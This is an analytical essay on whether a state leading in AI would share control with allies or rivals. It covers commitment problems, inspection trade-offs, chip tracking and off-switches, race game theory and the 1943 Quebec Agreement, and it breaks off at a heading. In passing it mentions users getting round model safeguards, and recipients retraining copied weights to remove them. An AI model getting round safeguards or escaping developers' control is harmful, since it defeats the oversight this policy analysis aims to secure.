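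A rival's AI programme can give the leading state a reason to share control in return for the rival's promise not to build its own system. But the partner would learn from joint work how to build one later. Like Iraq's Kurds, it could use what it had gained from sharing to act independently.

### Would a leader restrain itself?

In the theories discussed so far, the leading state shares power only when someone can threaten it. The political scientist John Ikenberry offers a different reason in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements after major wars. A state that has just won such a war is at the height of its power and can expect others to catch up. It could dominate them for a time, but it would have to keep forcing them to obey. Ikenberry argues that it may do better by accepting limits on its own power if others accept rules that suit it. Rules built into institutions are hard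 to change, so they can go on serving the winner after its power has faded. Weaker states agree because the institutions make the winner less likely to dominate or abandon them.

The main example is the United States after 1945. It helped create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and later NATO, and these institutions gave its allies regular opportunities to influence American policy. Ikenberry thinks democracies are especially good at such bargains, because foreign governments can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

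A strong objection is that the United States kept control of its most important weapons. It had a veto in the Security Council, an American officer has always commanded NATO's forces in Europe, and no ally could forbid the United States to use its own atomic bombs. American restraint applied to trade, money and military planning much more than to the decision to use force. A similar settlement for AI might give allies a say in safety standards and prices while the United States alone decided what its armed forces did with the best models.

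Ikenberry's argument also requires the leading state to expect its own decline. If American officials think their lead in AI will last only a few years, they have good reason to write favourable rules now and bind themselves to keep them. If they expect AI to make the lead permanent, which is the situation outside states have most reason to fear, they will see no later period of weakness to insure against and will have less reason to bind themselves.

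### What the theory predicts

A weak ally has no frontier developer and controls no essential supply. The theory predicts that it would get licensed use of AI and help with its cyber defences, perhaps at a low price, because a stronger ally is useful to the leading state. It would not get a veto or an enforceable guarantee, because it has nothing to withhold and could not build a good substitute. If Washington gave such a country either one without outside pressure, that would be evidence against the theory.

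A supplier that the leading state cannot replace should get more from it. The leading state has a reason to guarantee the supplier access to AI, and possibly to give it a say over matters that affect the supply. The leading state will probably make these concessions reluctantly and look for another source at the same time. A supplier that needs the leading state's military protection should get less than its place in the supply chain suggests, so the Netherlands and Taiwan may both get less than they hope for.

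The theory predicts that near-peer rivals are more likely to agree to mutual restraint than to share control. As long as the United States and China can hurt each other, each can limit particular uses of AI in return for similar limits from the other, and enforce the deal by threatening to drop its own limits. Washington would probably be most reluctant to give model weights or joint ownership to China, because China could do the most with them. China would need such a lasting share only if it expected to fall far behind, and by then Washington might prefer to wait until it no longer had to offer anything. The risk of a Chinese attack is highest during that wait, when China can see that it is losing its leverage but still has some to use.

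## Could a promise to share be kept?

Even if a leading state sincerely offered others a say over its AI, and they sincerely promised not to misuse it, each side would have to consider whether the other would keep its word once its position had changed. Elites faced the same problem within their own countries when they offered the poor payments instead of votes. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account of how the problem arises between states.

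### When power shifts too fast for a deal

War harms both sides, so there is always some division of the prize that both would prefer to fighting. Yet states sometimes fail to agree on one, even when they know each other's strength and motives perfectly. One reason, Fearon argues, is that a state that is gaining strength cannot bind itself not to demand more later. Its rival may then fight early to avoid having to accept a worse settlement, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

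In 1914, Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would act more aggressively in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but it would have had no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

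Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift in power has to be. With next year's prize worth 0.9 times this year's, as in the earlier examples, every possible deal fails if

0.9 × L₂ − L₁ > B − (L₁ + O₁)

Here L₁ and L₂ are what the leading state could expect from a war this year and from one next year, O₁ is what the outside state could expect from a war this year, and B is the whole prize over all years. The right-hand side is what the two states save by not fighting.

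Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, or 10 in total, and each state has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of it. Each state can expect 4 from a war, and peace saves the 2 that war would destroy. A deal to share the prize fails if the leading state's chance of winning will jump above about 83% next year.

This case is optimistic because it assumes that the outside state can collect everything saved by avoiding war. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and keeps those savings, so with the same numbers, a jump to just over 58% is enough to make the outside state fight. A government with much better AI would probably set the terms, so the lower figure seems the better guide. As in the earlier example of an outside state losing its leverage, if war were more destructive, the shift could be larger before the outside state would fight.

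*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. Much depends on how quickly power shifts. In Powell's model, if a state's chance of winning a war rises from 50% to 90% over ten years, a deal can still hold, because no single year's shift is larger than what the states save by not fighting.

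A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that Fearon believes both wanted to avoid.

Such concessions don't always lead to war. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one state gives up territory piece by piece. The two states never fight as long as each piece changes their odds of winning a war only slightly, but they may fight over something like a mountain pass, which changes the odds a lot at once. Powell finds that if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a jump of about 25 percentage points in those odds is enough to ensure a war. Even without a war, the state that keeps giving up territory does badly, because each concession leaves it only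 as well off as fighting would.

A leading state can share chips or computing time in small amounts. A model's weights are harder to divide, because half the file is of little use. The state could still share its models in smaller steps by handing over older ones first.

### What each side could take back

The leading state could break its promise by ordering the AI withdrawn, as Washington showed in June 2026. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that the order supposedly came after Amazon researchers demonstrated that users could get round the models' safeguards. If so, foreign customers lost the service because of a problem they had not caused.

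The recipient could break its promise by copying what it received. Nobody can recall a model's weights once another government has them. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). A recipient could therefore use relatively little computing power to retrain its copy for purposes the giver had forbidden. Know-how is just as hard to take back, since engineers who have learned a method can use it in their next project. Remote access gives away less, but a user can still collect a model's answers and train another model on them.

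The power to cut off remote access reassures the supplier but worries the customer, and handing over the weights has the opposite effect. But a single copy becomes less valuable as newer models overtake it. Suppose, using invented figures, that access to the newest American model is worth 10 a year to an ally, while a copy of today's model is worth 10 this year but loses 40% of its value every year. The totals discount later years, as before.

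| What the ally receives | Total value |
|---|---|
| Access that nobody can cut off | 100 |
| Access with a 20% chance each year of losing it for good | 36 |
| One copy of today's model | 22 |
| The same risky access, plus a copy of each year's model | 44 |

A copy of the weights alone is worth less to an ally than a service that the leading state might cut off. The copy is useful mainly as insurance for the first few years after a cut-off. An ally that gave up its own AI programme in return for one set of weights would be trading a lasting capability for one that soon goes out of date. It should ask for regular deliveries, but it would then depend on the leading state to keep making them.

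A leading state may have reason to give away something it could not take back. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by transferring some of its new strength to its rival, since this removes the rival's reason to attack. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes allowed others to make compensating gains. Transfers of chips or model weights could serve the same purpose between the United States and China, but the threat-enhancing effect would apply here too.

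Sealed machines might allow a compromise with an ally. Ansari describes proposed enclosures that would wipe their secrets if anyone tried to open them. The ally could keep the model in its own territory and run it without being able to copy it. If the machines had no remote switch, the supplier could not turn them off from abroad. But the designers of these enclosures say that achieving a high standard of physical security could take several years.

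### When inspection reveals too much

States would have less to fear from a broken promise if they could detect the breach early. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom agree to the inspections that would make this possible. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement.

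A simplified example shows when these two requirements conflict. Suppose a state would gain 4 by cheating unnoticed and lose 6 if inspectors caught it. To deter cheating, the inspectors need at least a 40% chance of catching it. Suppose the inspecting state would lose 5 by breaking the agreement, and learns military secrets worth 1 for every ten percentage points of detection. Inspection is safe up to a 50% chance of detection, because beyond that the secrets would be worth more than the state would lose by breaking the agreement. The two states can therefore agree on a level between 40% and 50%. If the same buildings held twice as many secrets, the safe limit would fall to 25%, and no agreement would be possible.

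Coe and Vaynman find that some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspection revealed nothing else of military value. Inspectors could then look as closely as they needed to, and neither side would have to trust the other.

Iraq is their clearest case of failure. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces. Together with the Cold War, these cases make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in important cases, but this share doesn't show how often it was the deciding obstacle.

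A promise to share control of AI looks hard to keep. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that agreements failed for almost every one that was both hard to tell from its civilian version and widely used in the economy and armed forces. They call this combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. An inspector would need to look inside an AI system to learn its purpose, and might learn much else in the process. The problem is worse for cyber weapons, because their usefulness depends on secrecy. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that listing cyber weapons ruins them, whereas shells are just as explosive after they are counted.

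Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they have. For example, governments might agree not to use it to attack each other's power grids. They could monitor compliance without opening their data centres to inspectors, but would learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

Better tools might also let inspectors learn one fact without learning others. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which UK AISI tested a model supplied by Anthropic. They put the test questions and the model's weights into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, which hid the questions from Anthropic and the weights from AISI. The test took less than two hours. No real secrets were at risk, because the partners used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. The trial is encouraging,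 but inspecting a rival's army would be much harder than testing a cooperative company's model.

The trade-off should be milder between allies. France, for example, has little reason to attack an American data centre, even if it learns about the centre's weaknesses. A shared project might also need less inspection. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that an international monopoly would require less invasive monitoring than limits on many separate national programmes, but might reduce national sovereignty.

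### What technical controls could add

To check an agreement on AI, states would have to confirm that the computing each side declares is what it claims to be, and that neither side has large amounts it has not declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
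- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

States could use the methods that rely on people fairly soon, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government that could silence its staff. A determined state could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a computing cluster's traffic so that rivals could verify it later.

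Undeclared computing may be the weakest point of a promise to share. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But a site a tenth of that size uses the same kind of cooling equipment as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search. They think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 chips in one place, but they do not rule it out.

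New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous model requires less computing power, so smaller hidden sites would matter more over time. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

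Other tools would give several governments direct power over the computing. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms, including these four:

| Mechanism | What it would establish | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of data centres | Whether known sites follow the rules at the time of a visit | Deployable now |
| Meters inside chips | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research: 18 months to 4 years, then about 4 more for wide use |
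| Divided keys | That no large training run starts without every party's approval | Speculative, with no prototype |
| Off-switches inside chips | That chips stop working unless their licence is renewed | Needs research |

Inspectors can report that a leading state has ignored its partners, but only the keys and switches would give the partners a veto. These are the least ready of the mechanisms, which is discouraging for shared control.

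Divided keys work like the rule that two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Designers have not settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one government did not respond. A key to training would also give a government no say over a finished model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) suggests a way to divide the model itself. Each participant holds only part of the weights, and the parts keep changing so that pieces taken at different times do not fit together. In principle, any government holding an essential part could stop the model by withdrawing it. But the design assumes that the project needs far more computing power than any participant has, which might not hold if the United States took part.

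How much power off-switches give the leading state's partners depends heavily on the voting rule. If chips need a licence from every government, any one of them can stop the leading state's AI, and could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. If a majority is enough, the leading state can protect itself by keeping the support of a few allies. If switching the chips off takes unanimous consent, the leading state can always refuse, so its partners have no veto. The chips would also remain on the leading state's territory, where its engineers could try to disable the switches. Chips made without a switch would keep working.

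Ansari therefore thinks the realistic aim is hardware that shows signs of tampering, since no hardware can keep out a determined state. Such hardware could not make a government keep its promise, but its partners would learn sooner if it broke the promise. The warning would be valuable if the partners had some way to respond and the government needed months or years to benefit from the breach, for instance because it had to make new chips. In Powell's terms, the controls would turn a sudden shift in power into a slower one.

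An ally with remote access might only want to check that it is getting the model it was promised. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proof that an answer came from a particular model as near-term, because the hardware exists and companies mainly need to build it into their services. Such proof would expose a supplier that secretly substituted a weaker model, but not one that kept a stronger model for its own armed forces.

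States also want to know more than they can verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that ideally an international body might approve the argument that a dangerous project is safe, called a safety case. Because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough, the report uses limits on training computation as a substitute. A government could respect such a limit and still use its models for something another government feared.

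### Would an agreement bind only one side?

Dodge and Hochberg think an agreement with China would be worse than none. American courts and agencies would enforce its terms on American companies, they argue, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored them. China is also behind in models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. And inspectors could not count anything useful, because the same model can draft both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access for as long as possible, and cite estimates that the West will keep control of these for five to ten years.

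Their claim that AI computing cannot be inspected goes too far for large data centres and new chips. It is much stronger for small sites and for checking what a declared data centre is doing. If inspectors could watch China closely enough without exposing too much, China's intentions would matter less, because cheating would bring a quick response. The disagreement is therefore mostly about verification, and the most useful verification tools are years away.

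The policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer has similar enforcement problems. They describe an alleged fraud in Singapore involving servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. A treaty that tracked chips could make such evasion harder. American law may also constrain the US government less than they suggest, at least towards foreigners, since one letter was enough to end foreign access to two models.

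The point about catching up is harder to answer, because equal limits would narrow the American lead even if China obeyed them. The agreement could set unequal limits, but China would then have less reason to sign.

A publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences acknowledges that Russia has repeatedly violated arms control agreements, but argues that American monitoring and timely responses helped prevent those violations from giving Russia a clear military advantage. An analysis in War on the Rocks adds that states have reached arms control agreements even in tense times. An agreement can therefore be worth having with a partner that cheats, provided the other side has time to react. But a rival might have far less time to react to a much better model trained in secret than to a banned missile.

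## Would a shared danger change the calculation?

Most of the bargains considered so far concern something that one state can keep from another. But if developers lost control of a very capable AI, the country that built it might suffer along with everybody else. Smaller accidents can spread too. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) gives the example of the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when stock-trading algorithms briefly wiped out more than a trillion dollars. A government that fears such accidents has a reason to care how carefully its rivals work and might pay them to stop that work.

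### Discoveries in return for leaving the race

Stafford and Trager model a race between a leader and a laggard. In each period, both states decide whether to spend money on research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. During the race, each state gets half the value of a discovery that both have, while the leader gets the full value of one that it has alone. After enough discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries that will take. The winner then benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

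The leader can also share some of its knowledge at the end of each period, which makes a deal possible. The laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. Under the deal, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. The laggard gets technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

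Whether the leader and the laggard agree to share depends on the gap between them. In one numerical example, they agree only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it were one behind, it would rather try to overtake, and if it were three behind, the leader would no longer fear it enough to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when everyday AI is valuable enough that a laggard would continue its research however far behind it fell. High stakes help because they give the leader more to fear from a race. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing in the example from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

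The danger of accidents can widen the range of possible deals. If accidents do enough harm, the leader will share even with a laggard that has almost no chance of winning, just to stop it from experimenting.

Sharing knowledge can sometimes persuade the laggard to stop racing when money cannot. If the leader pays the laggard to do nothing, the gap grows until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and keeps racing. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word. Acemoglu and Robinson's elite solved the same commitment problem by extending the vote, whereas here the laggard's lasting ability to rejoin the race solves it. Stafford and Trager also find that the knowledge-sharing deal can survive in some cases where the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing research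 in secret.

China might still refuse such a deal. It would have to accept that the United States would reach the breakthrough first, in return for technology that Chinese companies already get in part by following American ones. And the leader in this model shares a good deal of knowledge but no control.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

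1. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. Governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Without both of these premises, there would be little reason to race.
3. A rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. It would hold off only if it did not grasp the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself.
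4. AI would have to improve extremely fast to provide such an advantage, because otherwise rivals would keep up. Developers are most likely to lose control when AI improves that fast, and a race leaves them less time for safety work.
5. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have overwhelming power over their own country.
6. Each government should therefore prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to one in which everybody races.

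Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether or not its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it wants to race only if its rival races. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so even very imperfect inspections could be good enough.

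The fifth premise is the least likely to persuade decision-makers, since a president who wants more power at home may see the outcome it describes as a benefit. The fourth depends on a government believing that its own engineers might fail, and one of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a government could believe this and still go ahead. In the example, the United States is 90% sure that it can control superintelligence, but sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds, accepting a 10% risk to avoid a 20% one.

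An agreement could change this decision without making the engineers any less confident in their safety work. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back. But the more the United States trusts its own safety work, the better the verification it needs. If it were 99% sure of that work, it would need to be more than 99% sure that China was not building a superintelligence, and no method of verification discussed so far comes close to that.

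Governments may be confident, or at least unworried. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. This would make them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to worry about losing control. However, Rendall and colleagues do not think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, 20% may be too high, and the case for building is weaker.

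The trap also applies only to governments that want superintelligence itself. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American policymakers in 2024 wanted a general technological lead over China, which they think the United States could pursue without racing to build superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This seems doubtful, since American companies build the most capable models for ordinary customers, so an inspector might find no separate project.

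### When racing stops being the best reply

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for how large the danger would have to be to change the calculation. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how they work.

Two evenly matched states each decide whether to race or to hold back and put safety first. Winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −100 to both. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races alone has an 80% chance. If the winner raced, its AI causes a disaster with probability d, while a winner that held back has a safe AI. A state that races alone can then expect

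0.8 × [100(1 − d) − 100d] = 80 − 160d.

If the rival holds back, a state gets 50 by holding back too, so holding back is better than racing once d exceeds about 19%. If the rival races, racing gives 50 − 150d and holding back gives 20 − 80d, so holding back is better only if d exceeds about 43%.

| Chance of disaster (d) | If the rival holds back: race / hold back | If the rival races: race / hold back | Best reply |
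|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 / 50 | 50 / 20 | Race |
| 10% | 64 / 50 | 35 / 12 | Race |
| 20% | 48 / 50 | 20 / 4 | Do what the rival does |
| 50% | 0 / 50 | −25 / −20 | Hold back |

At 10%, both states race and get 35, although they would each get 50 if both held back. A danger of this size makes mutual restraint better for both states without making restraint the best choice for either one. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same feature. Players who always choose safe development earn 59 each. Players who always choose unsafe development earn 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse once the risk passes about 13%. But the unsafe choice still earns more in any single round.

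The threshold depends heavily on how a government compares disaster with defeat. If it thinks domination by its rival would be just as bad as a disaster, the 19% threshold in the example rises to 37.5%. If it thinks a disaster would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold falls to about 3%. Officials who agree about the technical risks could therefore still disagree about whether to race.

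Roussel and colleagues put the risk from racing at 15%, based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. According to the formulas, two equal states in a winner-take-all race, both fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, would hold back together if a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. For a state to hold back while its rival raced, a disaster would have to be nearly nine times as bad as winning would be good.

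These results change if one state is ahead. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If racing alone improves a state's odds as much as before, it would raise the United States' chance only from 80% to 94%, but China's from 20% to 50%. The United States would then prefer holding back alongside China to racing alone once d exceeded 7.5%, but China would prefer mutual restraint only once d exceeded 30%. At 25%, the United States would do best to hold back even if China raced. The leading state has more reason to slow down because racing improves its chance of winning less, but if it does, the other state can improve its own chance by racing.

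How far a laggard would exploit this may depend on how hostile the two states are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A belief in decisive strategic advantage therefore makes restraint harder, even though that belief is also the first premise of the Manhattan Trap.

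### Restraint, safety knowledge and control

People who say a common danger should bring states together may want them to agree to mutual limits on their AI, tell each other how to prevent accidents, or share control of it.

The payoff table supports restraint. If both states hold back, each gets 50, and neither needs a vote in the other's decisions. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a halt led by the United States and China, mainly covers what states would stop doing.

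As described earlier, safety knowledge can be worth sharing even with a rival that gives nothing in return, but sharing it can also backfire. Suppose the two equal states in the table face a 20% risk and trust each other enough to hold back from racing. If they then share a technique that halves the risk, racing becomes the best reply again. The race is safer than it would have been without the technique, but it leaves each state with 35 instead of the 50 it would have had if both had held back.

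Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe an effect in the opposite direction. In their model, two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Danger arises when the best AI gets ahead of safety research. When the firms are level, they do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the yearly risk from racing exceeds the profit growth they would give up. For example, if profits would grow by 30% a year at full speed and safety research advances half as fast, the risk would have to exceed about 15% a year. Faster safety research makes this restraint easier to sustain because the firms lose less by waiting.

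Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At low levels of risk, both sides race. At middling levels, either racing or restraint can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. At high levels, only restraint is stable. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest models for a time, because a side that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Sharing safety knowledge therefore seems most useful as part of an agreement to slow down, in which states also share some information about what they have built.

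A shared danger gives a leading state much less reason to share control than to seek restraint from its rivals. The United States may need China to hold back, but it does not need China's permission for its own actions. Giving China a veto would help if China could not otherwise trust the United States to hold back. The divided keys described earlier could provide such a veto over large training runs, but not over finished models.

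A shared danger gives outside states more reason to want control. France could suffer from an American accident, and slowing down its own companies would do little to prevent one. But Washington loses nothing by ignoring French fears, so France would still need something it could withhold from the United States. A leading state that fears accidents may even want to share less, because any government with a copy of the weights could remove the safeguards.

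### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. A company may sincerely fear an accident and also benefit commercially from rules meant to prevent one.

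At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess an advanced model's risks before training it or using it internally, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The government could block models it considered unsafe. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a better one. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the company already imposes a 14-day wait of this kind on itself.

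If Chinese companies did not wait, 90 days would be a large part of an American lead of about seven months. The lead would probably shrink by less than 90 days, though, because American companies could continue other work in the meantime and Chinese developers, who partly rely on following American models, would have less to follow.

Amodei still rejects a full pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that it is possible to build AI safely. His position closely resembles that of the confident leader in Katzke and Futerman's example, who admits the danger but thinks a rival's victory is more likely to end badly. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei has to believe good engineering and moderate caution will be enough, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's part in the race.

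According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics wanted them to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

The White House has mostly taken the other side. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a September report that he thought a smart president was enough to rein in AI. Vice President Vance had warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry. In the payoff table's terms, Trump and Vance speak as if the risk were small or defeat by China were about as bad as disaster. Roussel and colleagues see an opposite trend, pointing to expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But most of this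 evidence concerns researchers and the public, who do not decide whether the United States races.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the administration's position fails even by its own standards. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so giving up safeguards would give the United States only a brief lead. Someone in the White House could instead conclude from the same figures that the United States has no time to spare. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Congress may be more receptive after that, though Trump could veto a bill.

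An AI company that fears its rivals will press ahead if it slows down can ask Congress to slow all American companies at once. The United States and China have no legislature above them that could do the same. A law like the one Amodei proposes would at least give the US government clear authority to stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model. The government would need that authority before it could promise China any restraint, but only American officials would decide when to use it.

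## What did governments do with earlier military technologies?

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither the United States nor Britain would use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over the United States' most powerful weapon. Over the next thirty years, American governments also proposed international ownership of atomic energy, stationed nuclear weapons in allied countries and accepted a minority of the votes in a satellite system they had started. These cases are a small sample from one leading state, mostly during the Cold War, but in each of them the United States had a technology that other countries wanted a say in.

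### Britain's veto over the bomb

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Britain started a serious atomic bomb programme before the United States did, but ran short of resources during the war and moved its experts into the American project as a junior partner. In return, Britain got a veto over American use of the bomb and a promise that neither side would pass information to third countries without the other's agreement. It also got two of the six seats on a Combined Policy Committee, alongside three for the United States and one for Canada. The committee agreed on the programme of work and divided up scarce materials.

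The Americans kept most of the commercial value. Churchill gave up any claim to postwar industrial benefits beyond what the president considered fair, and the two sides would share know-how about large plants only case by case. This was the reverse of benefit-sharing, because Britain had a say over the weapon but little right to profit from it.

In July 1945, Britain consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan, as the 1943 Quebec Agreement required. British ministers hardly debated the matter, so the consent requirement was never tested by a disagreement between Britain and the United States.

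Britain's position after the war depended on promises that few people knew about. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text of the agreement. According to a note in US State Department records, the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy.

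In November 1945, President Truman signed another promise, this time of "full and effective cooperation." Britain later asked for help with its own plutonium reactors. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department memorandum, American officials objected that they would have to register any new agreement publicly with the United Nations, where they were about to negotiate over international control. They also disliked putting plutonium plants in a country so exposed to attack. Truman told British prime minister Clement Attlee that the promise covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant help with reactors.

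Congress then wrote the refusal into law with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which restricted the sharing of atomic information with all foreign countries, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement. When leading senators learned in 1947 that it gave Britain a veto over American use of the bomb, they insisted on ending the veto.

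Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Under an arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally, which gave Britain far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 they replaced the Quebec Agreement, including the veto, with a looser arrangement. The United States got most of the ore, and in return Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson admits that Washington shared less than London wanted.

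Washington made concessions when it needed British help, first to get scientists and later to get ore. But the veto gave Britain no means of making the Americans honor it. Once the scientists had done their work, the Americans lost little by ignoring their promises, so the agreement lacked the shift in power that Meng, Paine and Powell consider essential to power-sharing. In late 1950, after Truman hinted that he might use the bomb in Korea, Attlee flew to Washington. He came home with only a statement that the president wished to keep him informed.

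The United States shared more nuclear weapons information with Britain after Britain showed it could build the weapons alone. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law to allow the government to share weapon design information with allies that had already made substantial progress themselves. The two countries have worked closely on nuclear weapons ever since, but Britain never regained its veto over American use of them.

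### The Baruch Plan

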